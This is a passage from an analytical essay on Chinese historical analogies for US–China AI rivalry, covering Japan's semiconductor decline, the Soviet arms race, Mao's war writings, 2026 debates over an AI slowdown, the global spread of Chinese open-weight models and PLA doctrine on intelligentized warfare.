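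Samsung also kept building factories during slumps, when its Japanese rivals held back. Takashi Yunogami, a former Hitachi engineer, blames the rivals' quality standards. They had learned to make memory that would last 25 years in a mainframe, and kept making it that way when customers wanted cheap chips for personal computers. Japanese firms also did poorly in processors, and most continued to both design and manufacture their chips after TSMC began manufacturing for anyone with a design. The collapse of Japan's property and share prices after 1990 then left them with less money to invest. The Plaza Accord contributed to the bubble that preceded the collapse, because the Bank of Japan cut interest rates to help exporters cope with the strong yen. But the German mark rose about as much against the dollar, and West Germany had no comparable bubble.

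American pressure sped up Japan's decline in chips but was not its main cause. The claim that Washington cuts down *any* challenger is weaker still. In 1999 American officials let the Dutch firm ASML, but not its Japanese competitors, join research at US national laboratories on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML now makes. Washington may well have worried less about the Netherlands because it was smaller than Japan, but in that case the lesson applies only to challengers from large countries.

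Washington pressed Japan to buy more American chips, but it refuses to sell China the best ones. Japan agreed largely because it depended on American troops and customers. Nobody has offered China a similar agreement, and it has much less reason to sign one.

### The Soviet arms race

The Chinese Communist Party draws a mainly political lesson from the Soviet collapse. In a January 2013 speech, which *Qiushi* published in 2019, Xi Jinping blamed the Soviet party for losing control of ideology and disowning Lenin and Stalin. Scholars of economics and foreign policy have focused more on the cost of the arms race.

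By the 1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was spending 15 to 17 percent of its output on defence. The United States spent about 6 percent, from an economy at least twice as large. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, which threatened to open a new and very expensive competition. The Soviet Union also had difficulty buying what it lacked. It traded mostly with its own allies, paid for Western grain and machinery largely with oil and gas, and could not legally import the best Western computers.

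Feng Zhaokui trained in electronics and became a Japan specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In a 2017 article for the Shanghai journal *Global Review* (国际展望), he drew on this history to urge China to avoid an arms race of the few against the many. The phrase fits the Soviet Union, whose allies were mostly poor, while Washington's included West Germany and Japan. China risks the same position in chips, where the United States can call on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers and China has no ally with a comparable industry.

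Economic historians give the arms race a smaller part in the Soviet collapse than this story does. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer compared Soviet growth with that of other countries. They found that the main problem was falling returns on investment, as planners kept adding machinery that could not easily replace workers, and that defence spending contributed only modestly. Growth had been slowing since the 1950s, long before Reagan took office.

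SDI seems to have mattered even less. The arms researcher Pavel Podvig studied Soviet documents for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found that weapons designers had used the American plan to win approval mostly for projects they already had. Soviet scientists also advised that cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, would be enough. Soviet leaders worried about SDI and tried to end it through negotiation, but they did not bankrupt themselves to match it.

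Oil prices more than halved between 1985 and 1986, which hurt the Soviet Union, a country that relied partly on imported grain. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms then let factories raise wages without producing more, and the government printed money to cover its deficits. In *Collapse* (2021), the historian Vladislav Zubok blames the Soviet collapse mostly on these decisions and the struggle between Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin. A country with a smaller army might have survived them more easily, but it's hard to say more than that because the Soviet Union had spent heavily on its military for decades without collapsing.

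Budget shares may also miss the worst of the damage. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen includes the diversion of research to the military among the causes of the Soviet slowdown. If good engineers are scarce, employing them on missiles harms civilian industry more than the military budget shows. This version of Feng's warning applies to AI better than the one about bankruptcy, because China is short of advanced chips and experienced researchers and can't quickly get more of either by spending. In most other respects, China today looks little like the Soviet Union. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated China's military spending at 1.7 percent of GDP in 2024, and China exports more goods than any other country.

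### Who is overspending on AI?

In 2026, some Chinese commentators were applying the warning about ruinous spending to the United States. Yin Xiansheng argues in *美国下了一个“宇宙赌注”* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, that America has staked its national fortune on AI while China spreads its bets. Yin writes that data centres account for half of American business investment and that AI companies make up more than 40 percent of the stock market's value. China spends less than a fifth as much and also invests in other technologies, giving up some possible gains in exchange for resilience. Yin points out that AI may help to design a better warship but can't immediately build the shipyard.

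Yin took the phrase "cosmic bet" from the American political scientist Graham Allison, of Harvard. A Chinese translation of Allison's article had appeared on Huxiu three weeks earlier. Allison fears that if AI fails to deliver a productivity miracle, the resulting crash could disrupt American defence plans and damage foreign confidence in American power. In October the same translators, at IPP Review in Guangzhou, published an essay by the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The essay argues that a great power can afford any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three (虎嗅网, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*, 2026). It notes that the American government paid about $881 billion in interest in 2024, slightly more than it spent on defence. The translators called the essay's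 description of China as an "empire" ideologically biased, but recommended the rest.

The argument that America may be spending itself into decline thus reached Chinese readers partly through American authors, as Paul Kennedy's ideas had reached the analysts at CICIR. It is plausible as a warning about a financial bubble but weak as a parallel with the Soviet Union, because private investors are paying for much of the American build-out and can lose their money without the government falling. Data centres can also earn revenue, whereas Soviet missiles earned none. If AI raises productivity a good deal, China may regret spending a fifth as much as America.

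Other Chinese authors do want their government to spend more. Early in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studied the plan in work commissioned by the science ministry. They recommended that China increase research funding, train more specialists and bring talented people home from abroad. In the journal that published Feng's article, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) warned that American military AI could set off an arms race, but still advised China to greatly strengthen its own AI forces while working for global rules. Their advice is sensible if the rules come soon, but otherwise it leads to the race that Feng wanted to avoid.

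Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, doubt that the Cold War is a good guide. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, they argue that treating China and the United States as a new pair of superpowers oversimplifies the world and ignores everyone else. They also think that comparing AI to nuclear weapons hides differences in how the two technologies work. Private investors and third countries that use both sides' models, for example, are hard to fit into the Soviet parallel, which supports their argument.

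### Containment in three stages

Some Chinese accounts explain American containment without a historical parallel. In August 2026, Cai Cuihong, who studies American technology policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave one to the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, published in English as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai describes three stages. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, above all Huawei. The Biden administration tried to limit everything that goes into a frontier AI model, including chip design, memory and manufacturing equipment, and the "small yard" of controlled technologies kept growing. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, so the contest is now over the global AI market.

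In Cai's view, all three rest on the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. But Cai also describes Americans as divided. Nvidia wants to keep selling weaker chips to China, Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese models. Japan faced similar divisions in the United States in the 1980s, when American computer makers wanted the cheap memory that American chipmakers were trying to keep out.

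Cai also doesn't expect pressure to make China stronger automatically. In Cai's view, pressure first raises costs, then encourages Chinese firms to find substitutes, and might lead to a leap in capability only after a long time. If China responds with duplicated projects and poor substitutes, pressure could make the gap permanent. Cai is cautious about spending too. When the interviewer brought up the American AI scholar Gary Marcus, who wants Washington to stop treating AI as a zero-sum game, Cai explained Marcus's fear of an arms race of "high cost, low profit and high risk". Cai agreed that nobody will win AI once and for all, but added that cooperation can't replace competition while chips and military uses remain so valuable.

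Cai's advice on other countries is perhaps the best available answer to Feng's problem of the few against the many. Cai says China should give France, Japan and South Korea another supplier, and so more bargaining power, rather than try to pull them onto its side. Unlike the Soviet Union, which never had much to offer such countries, China has cheap models that anyone can download, although foreign customers still worry about data security.

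### The American calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. Two days later, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that targeted China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The same day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, complained of "fear-mongering".

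Much of the suspicion came from Amodei's essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes its request that Washington not sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. A reader who had learned about Toshiba would recognise the combination of a security argument and a commercial advantage in the same document.

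The fullest version of the Chinese argument appeared on 16 September in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, for which Qi (2026) interviewed three experts for Global Times. By then Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had rejected a moratorium because it would make America lose its edge over China. The experts thought Johnson and Amodei wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said a leader whose advantage is shrinking would like everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, said Americans always assume that others will do to them what they would do to others.

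Two days later Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) compared the executives' words with their conduct. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's data centres over ten years and had not paused its own work. OpenAI had just released a new model. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the leaders were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting rules. Liu Dian of Fudan added that large companies could afford safety audits but small ones would struggle to. Some Americans said much the same, including the former White House AI official David Sacks, who called the proposal "a regulatory capture".

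These are fair questions about motive, but they don't settle what the proposal would do. Global Times mentions that Amodei wanted to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development, which is a strange demand if the only aim is to let American companies keep advancing. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Altman suggested the two presidents could win a Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. A company that takes the dangers seriously might still want its own side to stay ahead, because a lead gives that side room to slow down. The experts' theory also has the same fault as CICIR's laws. If both calls to slow AI and refusals to slow it are containment, no American position could count as evidence against the theory. The Chinese reading is correct, however, about the chip controls, which restrict China alone.

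All of this comes from a newspaper that chooses its experts, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers believe. But some of the scepticism seems to reflect more than the newspaper's choice of experts. Taiwan's Central News Agency, relaying a New York Times report, quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, who asks how a Party with such control over society could be persuaded to fear a program running on a computer. China had also just updated its AI safety framework, under which developers need official approval before releasing a model to the public, so its officials may feel they can already restrain the technology.

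Few prominent people in China publicly took the American calls at face value. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and venture investor, came close. On 29 September, Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* quoted him as saying that developers should put more effort into testing models for reliability and security "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities". This is close to Amodei's proposal without the chip controls, though Zhang may not have been replying to it. Even some critics accept that the danger is real. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites experts who called for cooperation and warned that the winner of the race will face the same risks as the loser. A Tsinghua University report had already argued for cooperation on AI safety in June, before Amodei made his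 proposal.

Chinese experts were still resisting the calls for a slowdown in December, at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. "Development is paramount," Gao said, and China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala) reports that other speakers also wanted safety measures alongside continued research. Gao's objection does not depend on American motives. Someone who believes that China suffered for two centuries because it missed earlier industrial revolutions would have reason to refuse a slowdown even if Amodei had never mentioned chips.

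## Mao's war writings applied to AI competition

Japan and the Soviet Union both fell behind the United States, so Chinese writers who want a case in which the weaker side wins often turn to Mao Zedong's wars. Two of Mao's ideas now appear in their writing about AI. One is that a large, weak country can beat a strong invader by prolonging the war. The other is that a movement too weak to take the cities should start in the countryside.

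### The long war with Japan

Japan began its full-scale invasion of China in July 1937 and within six months had taken Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing. The Communists were then the junior partner in an alliance with the ruling Nationalists. Between 26 May and 3 June 1938, Mao gave a series of lectures on the war at Yan'an, the Communists' base in the north-west. A Party weekly printed them on 1 July. They are about 50,000 characters long, according to the Marxism Research Network, which is the length of a short book.

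In *On Protracted War*, Mao (1938) argued against two groups of Chinese. Defeatists thought China's inferior weapons made defeat certain and the country should compromise. Optimists, excited by a couple of victories, expected to win quickly, and some had counted on the Soviet Union to send troops.

Mao acknowledged that strong countries often swallow weak ones, but he argued that China could outlast Japan because of other differences between them. Japan was fairly small and short of soldiers and raw materials, its brutality would unite the Chinese, and foreign governments would gradually turn against it. China had room to retreat and people to replace its losses. These advantages would take years to have their full effect, and China had to survive until then.

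Mao divided the war against Japan into three stages. In the first, Japan advances while China defends, giving up territory and avoiding any battle that could destroy its armies. The second stage, stalemate, begins when Japan runs short of troops and stops to hold what it has taken. Guerrillas attack behind Japanese lines until Japan holds only about a third of the occupied areas. Mao expected this to be the most painful stage, with growing calls for compromise, but also the pivotal one, because the balance of strength would reverse. In the third stage, the counter-offensive, China's regular armies drive the Japanese back to the Yalu River, on the Korean border. Mao gave no dates for the later stages and said nobody could "cast a horoscope" for the war.

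Mao was right about the stalemate. Japan took Wuhan and Guangzhou in October 1938, as he had thought it might, and the front then moved fairly little for five years. His prediction of a Chinese counter-offensive was much less accurate. In 1944 Japan launched its largest offensive of the war in China, and it still had more than a million soldiers there when it surrendered in August 1945, after the American atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria. Chinese resistance had tied those soldiers down, but China needed other countries to defeat Japan. Mao had written that China's strength alone would not be enough. It is hard to see which country would give China similar help against the United States.

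### Villages before cities

"Encircling the cities from the countryside" (农村包围城市) comes from the civil war between the Communists and the Nationalists. In 1927 the Communists tried to seize several cities, failed, and retreated to the hills. Mao (1938) explained the reasoning to the Central Committee eleven years later. In capitalist countries, he thought, Communists should organise legally for a long time and then take the cities first, as the Bolsheviks had done in Russia. Chinese Communists had no parliament to use and no legal right to organise strikes, so they had to do the reverse. They could raise soldiers and food in the villages, where their enemies were weak.

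Mao meant the strategy of gathering strength in the villages to be temporary. With victory close, Mao (1949) announced in his March *Report to the Second Plenary Session of the Seventh Central Committee* that this period had ended and that the cities would now lead. By then the Party's field armies, which the villages had made possible, had 2.1 million men and had destroyed the main Nationalist forces in huge conventional battles that guerrillas could not have won.

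In 1965 Mao's defence minister extended the idea to the whole world. He described North America and Western Europe as the world's cities, and Asia, Africa and Latin America as its countryside. The strategy suffered a setback within months, when the Indonesian army began to destroy the largest Communist party outside Communist-ruled countries. The regions he called the countryside had their own governments and armies, many of which did not want a revolution. Yet this global version is the closest to what some Chinese writers now propose for AI.

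### Di Dongsheng's immortals and craftsmen

Di Dongsheng (翟东升), a deputy dean at Renmin University, often exchanges views with officials at China's economic planning agency and foreign ministry. In September 2025 he gave his own opinions on AI in an essay for one of the university's journals. Sinification published the essay in English as *China's AI Strategy*.

Di compares American AI development to a Daoist's search for immortality. He writes that Americans expect a general-purpose model to have a sudden moment of enlightenment, the "singularity", after which the model would match or surpass the best experts in every field, improve itself faster and faster, and give the United States victory over China. He compares Chinese companies to an old craftsman who keeps getting better at his trade. In his account, they put AI to work in mines, ports and hospitals and earn money from customers from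 the start, an approach he calls "AI plus". His main example is MegaRobo, which automates laboratories so that experiments can run day and night. He was most impressed by its factory café, where two robot arms can make a thousand drinks a day.

Some Americans hold the belief Di describes. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes and questions Washington's view that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. Other Chinese scholars draw the same contrast as Di. In *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping suggests that resilience may matter more in the rivalry than the ability to make breakthroughs.

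The contrast is less accurate about China. Di admits that DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies also pursue general-purpose AI, and his strategy depends on their models, even though he teases Americans for building the same kind. He says these companies all release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while American companies keep theirs closed. He argues that China prevents an American monopoly and wins over foreign developers by letting other countries "hitch a free ride", and he compares this to encircling the cities from the countryside.

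Di introduces this idea with "If I understand correctly" and describes the effect of what Chinese companies do more than any plan behind it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats government support as a substantial but partial cause of the success of Chinese open-weight models, and warns that it may not continue. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an English article from Xinhua, describes the same models more gently for foreign readers, as a way to close the "intelligence gap" for less developed nations.

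Di wants the state to go much further. He thinks the winner will be whoever gets more data and cash flow from the six billion people outside China and the United States. He would use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese self-driving cars, household robots, teaching and surgical systems, and even military systems. He argues that China should adopt a "land-grabbing" mentality and sell "even at a loss if necessary".

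Giving models away does little for that aim. A hospital in Kenya that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba neither data nor money. Cars, robots and online services could supply both, but foreign governments also have more reason to distrust them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, identifies another benefit of open models, which is that foreign developers adapt Chinese models, leading to further improvements and then to wider use. This is a better argument for open models than Di's, although competitors can also learn from the improvements.

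### Di's forecasts fifteen months later

Di expected enthusiasm for AI to become hysterical and the bubble to burst between 2026 and 2030. It had not burst by early December 2026. In November Anthropic held the largest public offering of shares on record, and investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported the bank's warning that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Di may still be right, but his forecast covers five years and does not specify how far prices would have to fall.

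Di's comparison with the dot-com crash also favors China less than he suggests. The Nasdaq fell by more than 70 percent, but American companies still came to dominate the internet. Di himself writes that the spread of the internet brought the United States enormous advantages. Rebecca Arcesati, who introduces the translation, adds that China may have its own AI bubble, although its economy is better at tolerating low profits.

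Di's second forecast was that AI may keep getting closer to the singularity without ever reaching it. He called the dream of superintelligence a comfort for American companies that were losing to Chinese ones. The forecast looks much less plausible now. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

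Software has changed as quickly. In 2025 Di reported that some companies worked less efficiently when they used AI to write code. By late 2026 AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how engineers with coding agents twice broke a record for factoring the large numbers used in encryption. But Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research and found that none met its standard for employees on any task. No model has mastered every field, so the singularity as Di describes it has not happened. He was still wrong to dismiss the American approach as a comforting dream, and his craftsmen will have trouble if general models learn to do their work.

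Di also predicted that AI would destroy jobs and create few new ones, so that work would become a privilege. He expected governments to hand out benefits according to how much trouble each group could cause. That is a blunt forecast from a professor in a country where the Party prizes social stability. In the United States, Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study that found about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The researchers named AI as a possible cause. The loss is consistent with Di's worry about graduates, but so far job growth elsewhere has more than offset it.

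Di predicted that China would probably begin a "strategic counterattack" in chips within five years. He thought the American offensive had already reached a stalemate, because China had turned down the weakened chips that Nvidia offered it. He also expected slow growth in electricity supply to hold back American computing. The counterattack has not yet come, since China's best processors still trail Nvidia's. The essay's weakest argument, about talent, is that Chinese people have an innate ethnic gift for mathematics, which Di supports with photographs of Olympiad winners and AI teams.

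### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly among developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. The Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. Developers also adapt existing models into new ones, and by February 70 percent of these new models were based on a Chinese model. In July, Long's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* found that the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, were all Chinese.

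Download counts, however, are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. Automated software tests may download the same small model repeatedly, while a bank can download a model once and run it for thousands of employees. Different counts can also be hard to reconcile. Zhang Weilan (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, reports that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August. At the pace Lambert and Brand measured in February, it would have had about 920 million. Either the pace roughly tripled or the two counts cover different models.

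Ordinary users were much slower to switch. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) estimated visits to American and Chinese chatbot websites across 135 countries. Their summary of the work puts the American share at about 93 percent in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. That figure is more than a year old, and website visits don't include use of models inside other companies' products, where open-weight models are most likely to be.

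Some of China's clearest gains are in places that would count as cities in Mao's comparison, such as South Korea, a rich American ally. Ma Tong (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* that developers there based 49.3 percent of the models they released between January and August 2026 on Chinese models, up from 22 percent in 2025. They based 35.9 percent on American models.

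Much of the growth is also inside China. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 37.1 percent of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, after adjustment for other differences between the papers. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2 percent, half the share of those papers that used open-weight models from elsewhere.

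There is less evidence from the poorer countries that Di cares about most. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* found that DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where the main American chatbots are mostly unavailable. It was also gaining users in Africa, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 15.4 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5 percent in the North. The South may already have more users because its population is much larger. But those users have less money to spend, which makes it harder to generate the cash flow Di wants.

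China could also lose these developers as quickly as it won them. Meta's Llama models were the base for 44 percent of newly adapted models in August 2024, but only 11 percent by February 2026. Lambert and Brand also found that recent open models from OpenAI and Nvidia had spread unusually fast for their size, so American companies have not left this market to China. Mao's villages supplied the Party with soldiers and food, whereas a developer who downloads Qwen for free has no obligation to Alibaba and can later switch models.

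### "Strategic stalemate" with the United States

When Donald Trump raised tariffs on China in April 2025, Chinese commentators urged people to reread Mao's *On Protracted War*. In May 2026 Benjamin Nuland, a history student at Yale, published a study of how Chinese writers apply it to the United States. Some of these writers use it much as Mao did, to argue against both people who think China must give in and people who think America is about to collapse.

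The scholar Huang Renwei has developed the comparison furthest. He thinks the United States and China entered a strategic stalemate (战略相持) around 2021 and may stay in it until about 2050. In his view, the United States is strong but declining, while China is rising but still weaker, and their economies depend on each other so much that neither can break away without hurting itself. Huang expects periods of confrontation lasting three to five years, with calmer intervals in which China should absorb the shocks and prepare for the next round. Wang Wen, of Renmin University, is more confident, arguing that the two countries are already in the same class in economic size, military power in the western Pacific and the appeal of their systems.

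These authors change how Mao's theory ends. Mao wanted to drive the Japanese out, but they hope the United States will accept China as an equal. Nuland thinks Huang cannot decide whether the stalemate is an end point or a stage on the way to dominance. To reassure Americans, China has to treat the stalemate as lasting, but in Mao's theory the stalemate was meant to prepare an attack. Chinese historians still teach it that way. Wang Zhe, in *Mao Zedong's Important Thesis on the Strategic Stalemate Stage*, stresses that Mao called it transitional and the pivot of the war. An American official who reads both Huang and Mao could reasonably doubt the reassurance.

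Nuland objects mainly that China and the United States are not at war. In 1938 China was fighting to survive, so almost any sacrifice made sense. Today the two governments compete for influence, and treating this as a war can make retaliation seem normal. He also objects to the assumption that time must favour China. America's troubles may pass, while China has debts and an ageing population. Writers who make this assumption can blame any setback on a lack of "fighting spirit", so bad results do not make them reconsider.

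Nuland's comparison is persuasive, but he shows less about its influence on policy. He acknowledges that leaders often use historical analogies to justify what they already want to do, and China would probably have answered the tariffs even if no one had reread Mao. The language of rivalry between equals does not have to lead to hostility. In *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, Shen and Dong (2026), who work at a Renmin University institute, describe China and the United States as running level in AI and conclude that the two countries should cooperate more.

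### Patience, losses and poorer countries

A Chinese leader who took these ideas seriously would be patient. China would not need to win in AI by any particular date, and it could avoid a dangerous confrontation while its position improved. But Nuland points out that the same patience can make a government turn down a good compromise because it expects better terms later. Mao refused in advance to let Japan keep any Chinese territory, which was sensible with an invader, but trading partners usually both do better by settling for part of what they want.

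Such a leader would also accept heavy losses. Di's willingness to sell AI below cost fits this attitude, as do subsidies for chipmakers with poor yields. Historians estimate that about 14 million to 20 million Chinese people died in the war with Japan, but the alternative was conquest. An AI company that loses money in Nigeria has no such excuse, and it might be wasting money that China needs at home.

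The comparison is probably most useful for its attention to poorer countries. American companies earn most in rich markets, so cheap models that work in many languages could win customers and goodwill for China elsewhere. But Di's talk of seizing land would alarm the governments he wants to attract. They may use the cheap Chinese models and still buy American ones, and they can object if subsidised Chinese products ruin their own companies.

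The war comparison fits trade worst. Japan's occupation of China became more expensive the longer it lasted, whereas American companies can profit from selling to China for as long as both sides allow it. The United States and its allies buy a large share of China's exports, so an American collapse would hurt Chinese factories. The two governments also have dangers to manage together. According to a Tsinghua University report, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI.

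Mao's theory could also fail if a lead in AI compounds, because China would then fall further behind by waiting. Mao expected Japan to weaken as it advanced, because it had to spread its soldiers over more territory. An AI company that pulls ahead may instead get stronger, because it can use its best models to design the next ones. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on Navier–Stokes could presumably work on AI research too, and a country short of chips can't run as many.

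The small gap between the best American and Chinese models suggests that this had not happened by late 2026. Learning from published research and other companies' models helps Chinese developers keep up. But the comparison covers only released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

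## Chinese military writing on AI and the history of warfare

PLA officers still quote Mao, but most of their writing on AI relies on a history that divides warfare into stages by the dominant weapons of each period. They expect the next stage to be intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI shapes command, weapons and decisions. Many also think that an army that is behind in one stage can catch up at the start of the next. Xi makes a similar argument about industrial revolutions.

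### The stages of warfare

A contributor to PLA Daily (2019), the armed forces' newspaper, counted four stages of warfare so far. Soldiers fought with "cold" weapons such as swords and bows, then with firearms, and then with the tanks, warships and aircraft of mechanized war. The fourth stage is informatized (信息化) war, in which networks and sensors guide precision weapons. Hsieh Yu-lin explains in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (2020), an article for Taiwan's air force journal, that the PLA regards intelligentized war as the fifth.

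The PLA Daily contributor also argued that a new stage begins only when equipment changes in kind, followed by the way armies are organised and fight. By that test the fifth stage had not begun in 2019, because wars at the time mixed several stages and were only moving towards an advanced form of informatized war. Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), doubted that AI would start a new stage at all. In their view, it makes informatized war more effective by providing cheaper unmanned weapons and networks that are harder to break.

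Their disagreement matters because the hope of catching up depends on AI replacing informatized war with a new kind of war. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reports that in 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior technology official at the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on the bend. If AI only improves informatized war, the United States keeps the advantage of its better networks and longer experience.

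The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own older fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up, but Britain then built more of the new ships than Germany did. The change to informatized war is even less encouraging. In the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, saw earlier than most Americans how far sensors, computers and guided missiles would change warfare. But Soviet industry couldn't supply the electronics, so the United States, already the leading military power, gained most from the new stage. China has a much stronger electronics industry than the Soviet Union had, but it is also short of the most advanced chips.

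### The shock of 1991

Chinese officers were studying foreign wars before they became preoccupied with American ones. The Arab–Israeli war of 1973 helped persuade them to give up Mao's plan of luring an invader deep into China, because modern tanks and missiles would make the retreat too damaging. The Gulf War of 1991 alarmed them more. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq for over five weeks and then defeated its army in a hundred hours on the ground. Kumar (2026) points out in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* that much of Iraq's equipment was Soviet and that the PLA was relying on copies of Soviet designs.

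Within days of the ceasefire, the Central Military Commission ordered the whole PLA to study the war. In June 1991 Jiang Zemin, the Party's leader, admitted that China was far behind in weapons and that some of the gaps were growing. Adopting a new strategy still took almost two years, because the Party's leaders had been divided since the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. They agreed on economic reform again in 1992. The Commission then held a special meeting on strategy on 13 January 1993, the starting point of Lai's *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*. Jiang told the PLA to prepare for local wars under "high-technology conditions". Over the next decade the PLA cut 700,000 soldiers and rewrote its operating rules so that the army, navy and air force would fight together.

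Kumar argues that later American wars had similar effects. He thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned the PLA decisively towards joint warfare and led to the regional theatre commands it set up in 2015–16. That overstates the Iraq war's influence, since the PLA had already issued its new joint operating rules in 1999.

The PLA may also have learned too narrow a lesson from the Gulf War. The National Interest's *What Scares China's Military* attributes the coalition's victory partly to American and British soldiers' training and skill in conventional manoeuvre, which were far better than the Iraqis'. An army that copies American technology or adopts AI without comparable training could be disappointed by the result.

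### How PLA authors expect to fight

In August 2020 the PLA's National Defense University revised *Science of Military Strategy*, its main textbook for senior officers. Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University compared it with the 2017 edition in his China Brief article *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. The postscript cites the shift from informatized to intelligentized warfare as one reason for the revision. Most chapters on the separate services now call for intelligentized equipment. The editors also changed the basic form of operations to "multi-domain integrated joint operations", which cover space, cyberspace and people's perceptions as well as land, sea and air.

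Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the textbook a decisive turn that made intelligentized war the dominant model. Wuthnow found no fundamental rethinking, and the textbook's chapter on war planning supports him, since it still describes intelligentization as a feature of "informatized local wars". The book is also teaching material, though its writers probably had access to classified strategy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* warns that outsiders can't really gauge its influence on PLA leaders.

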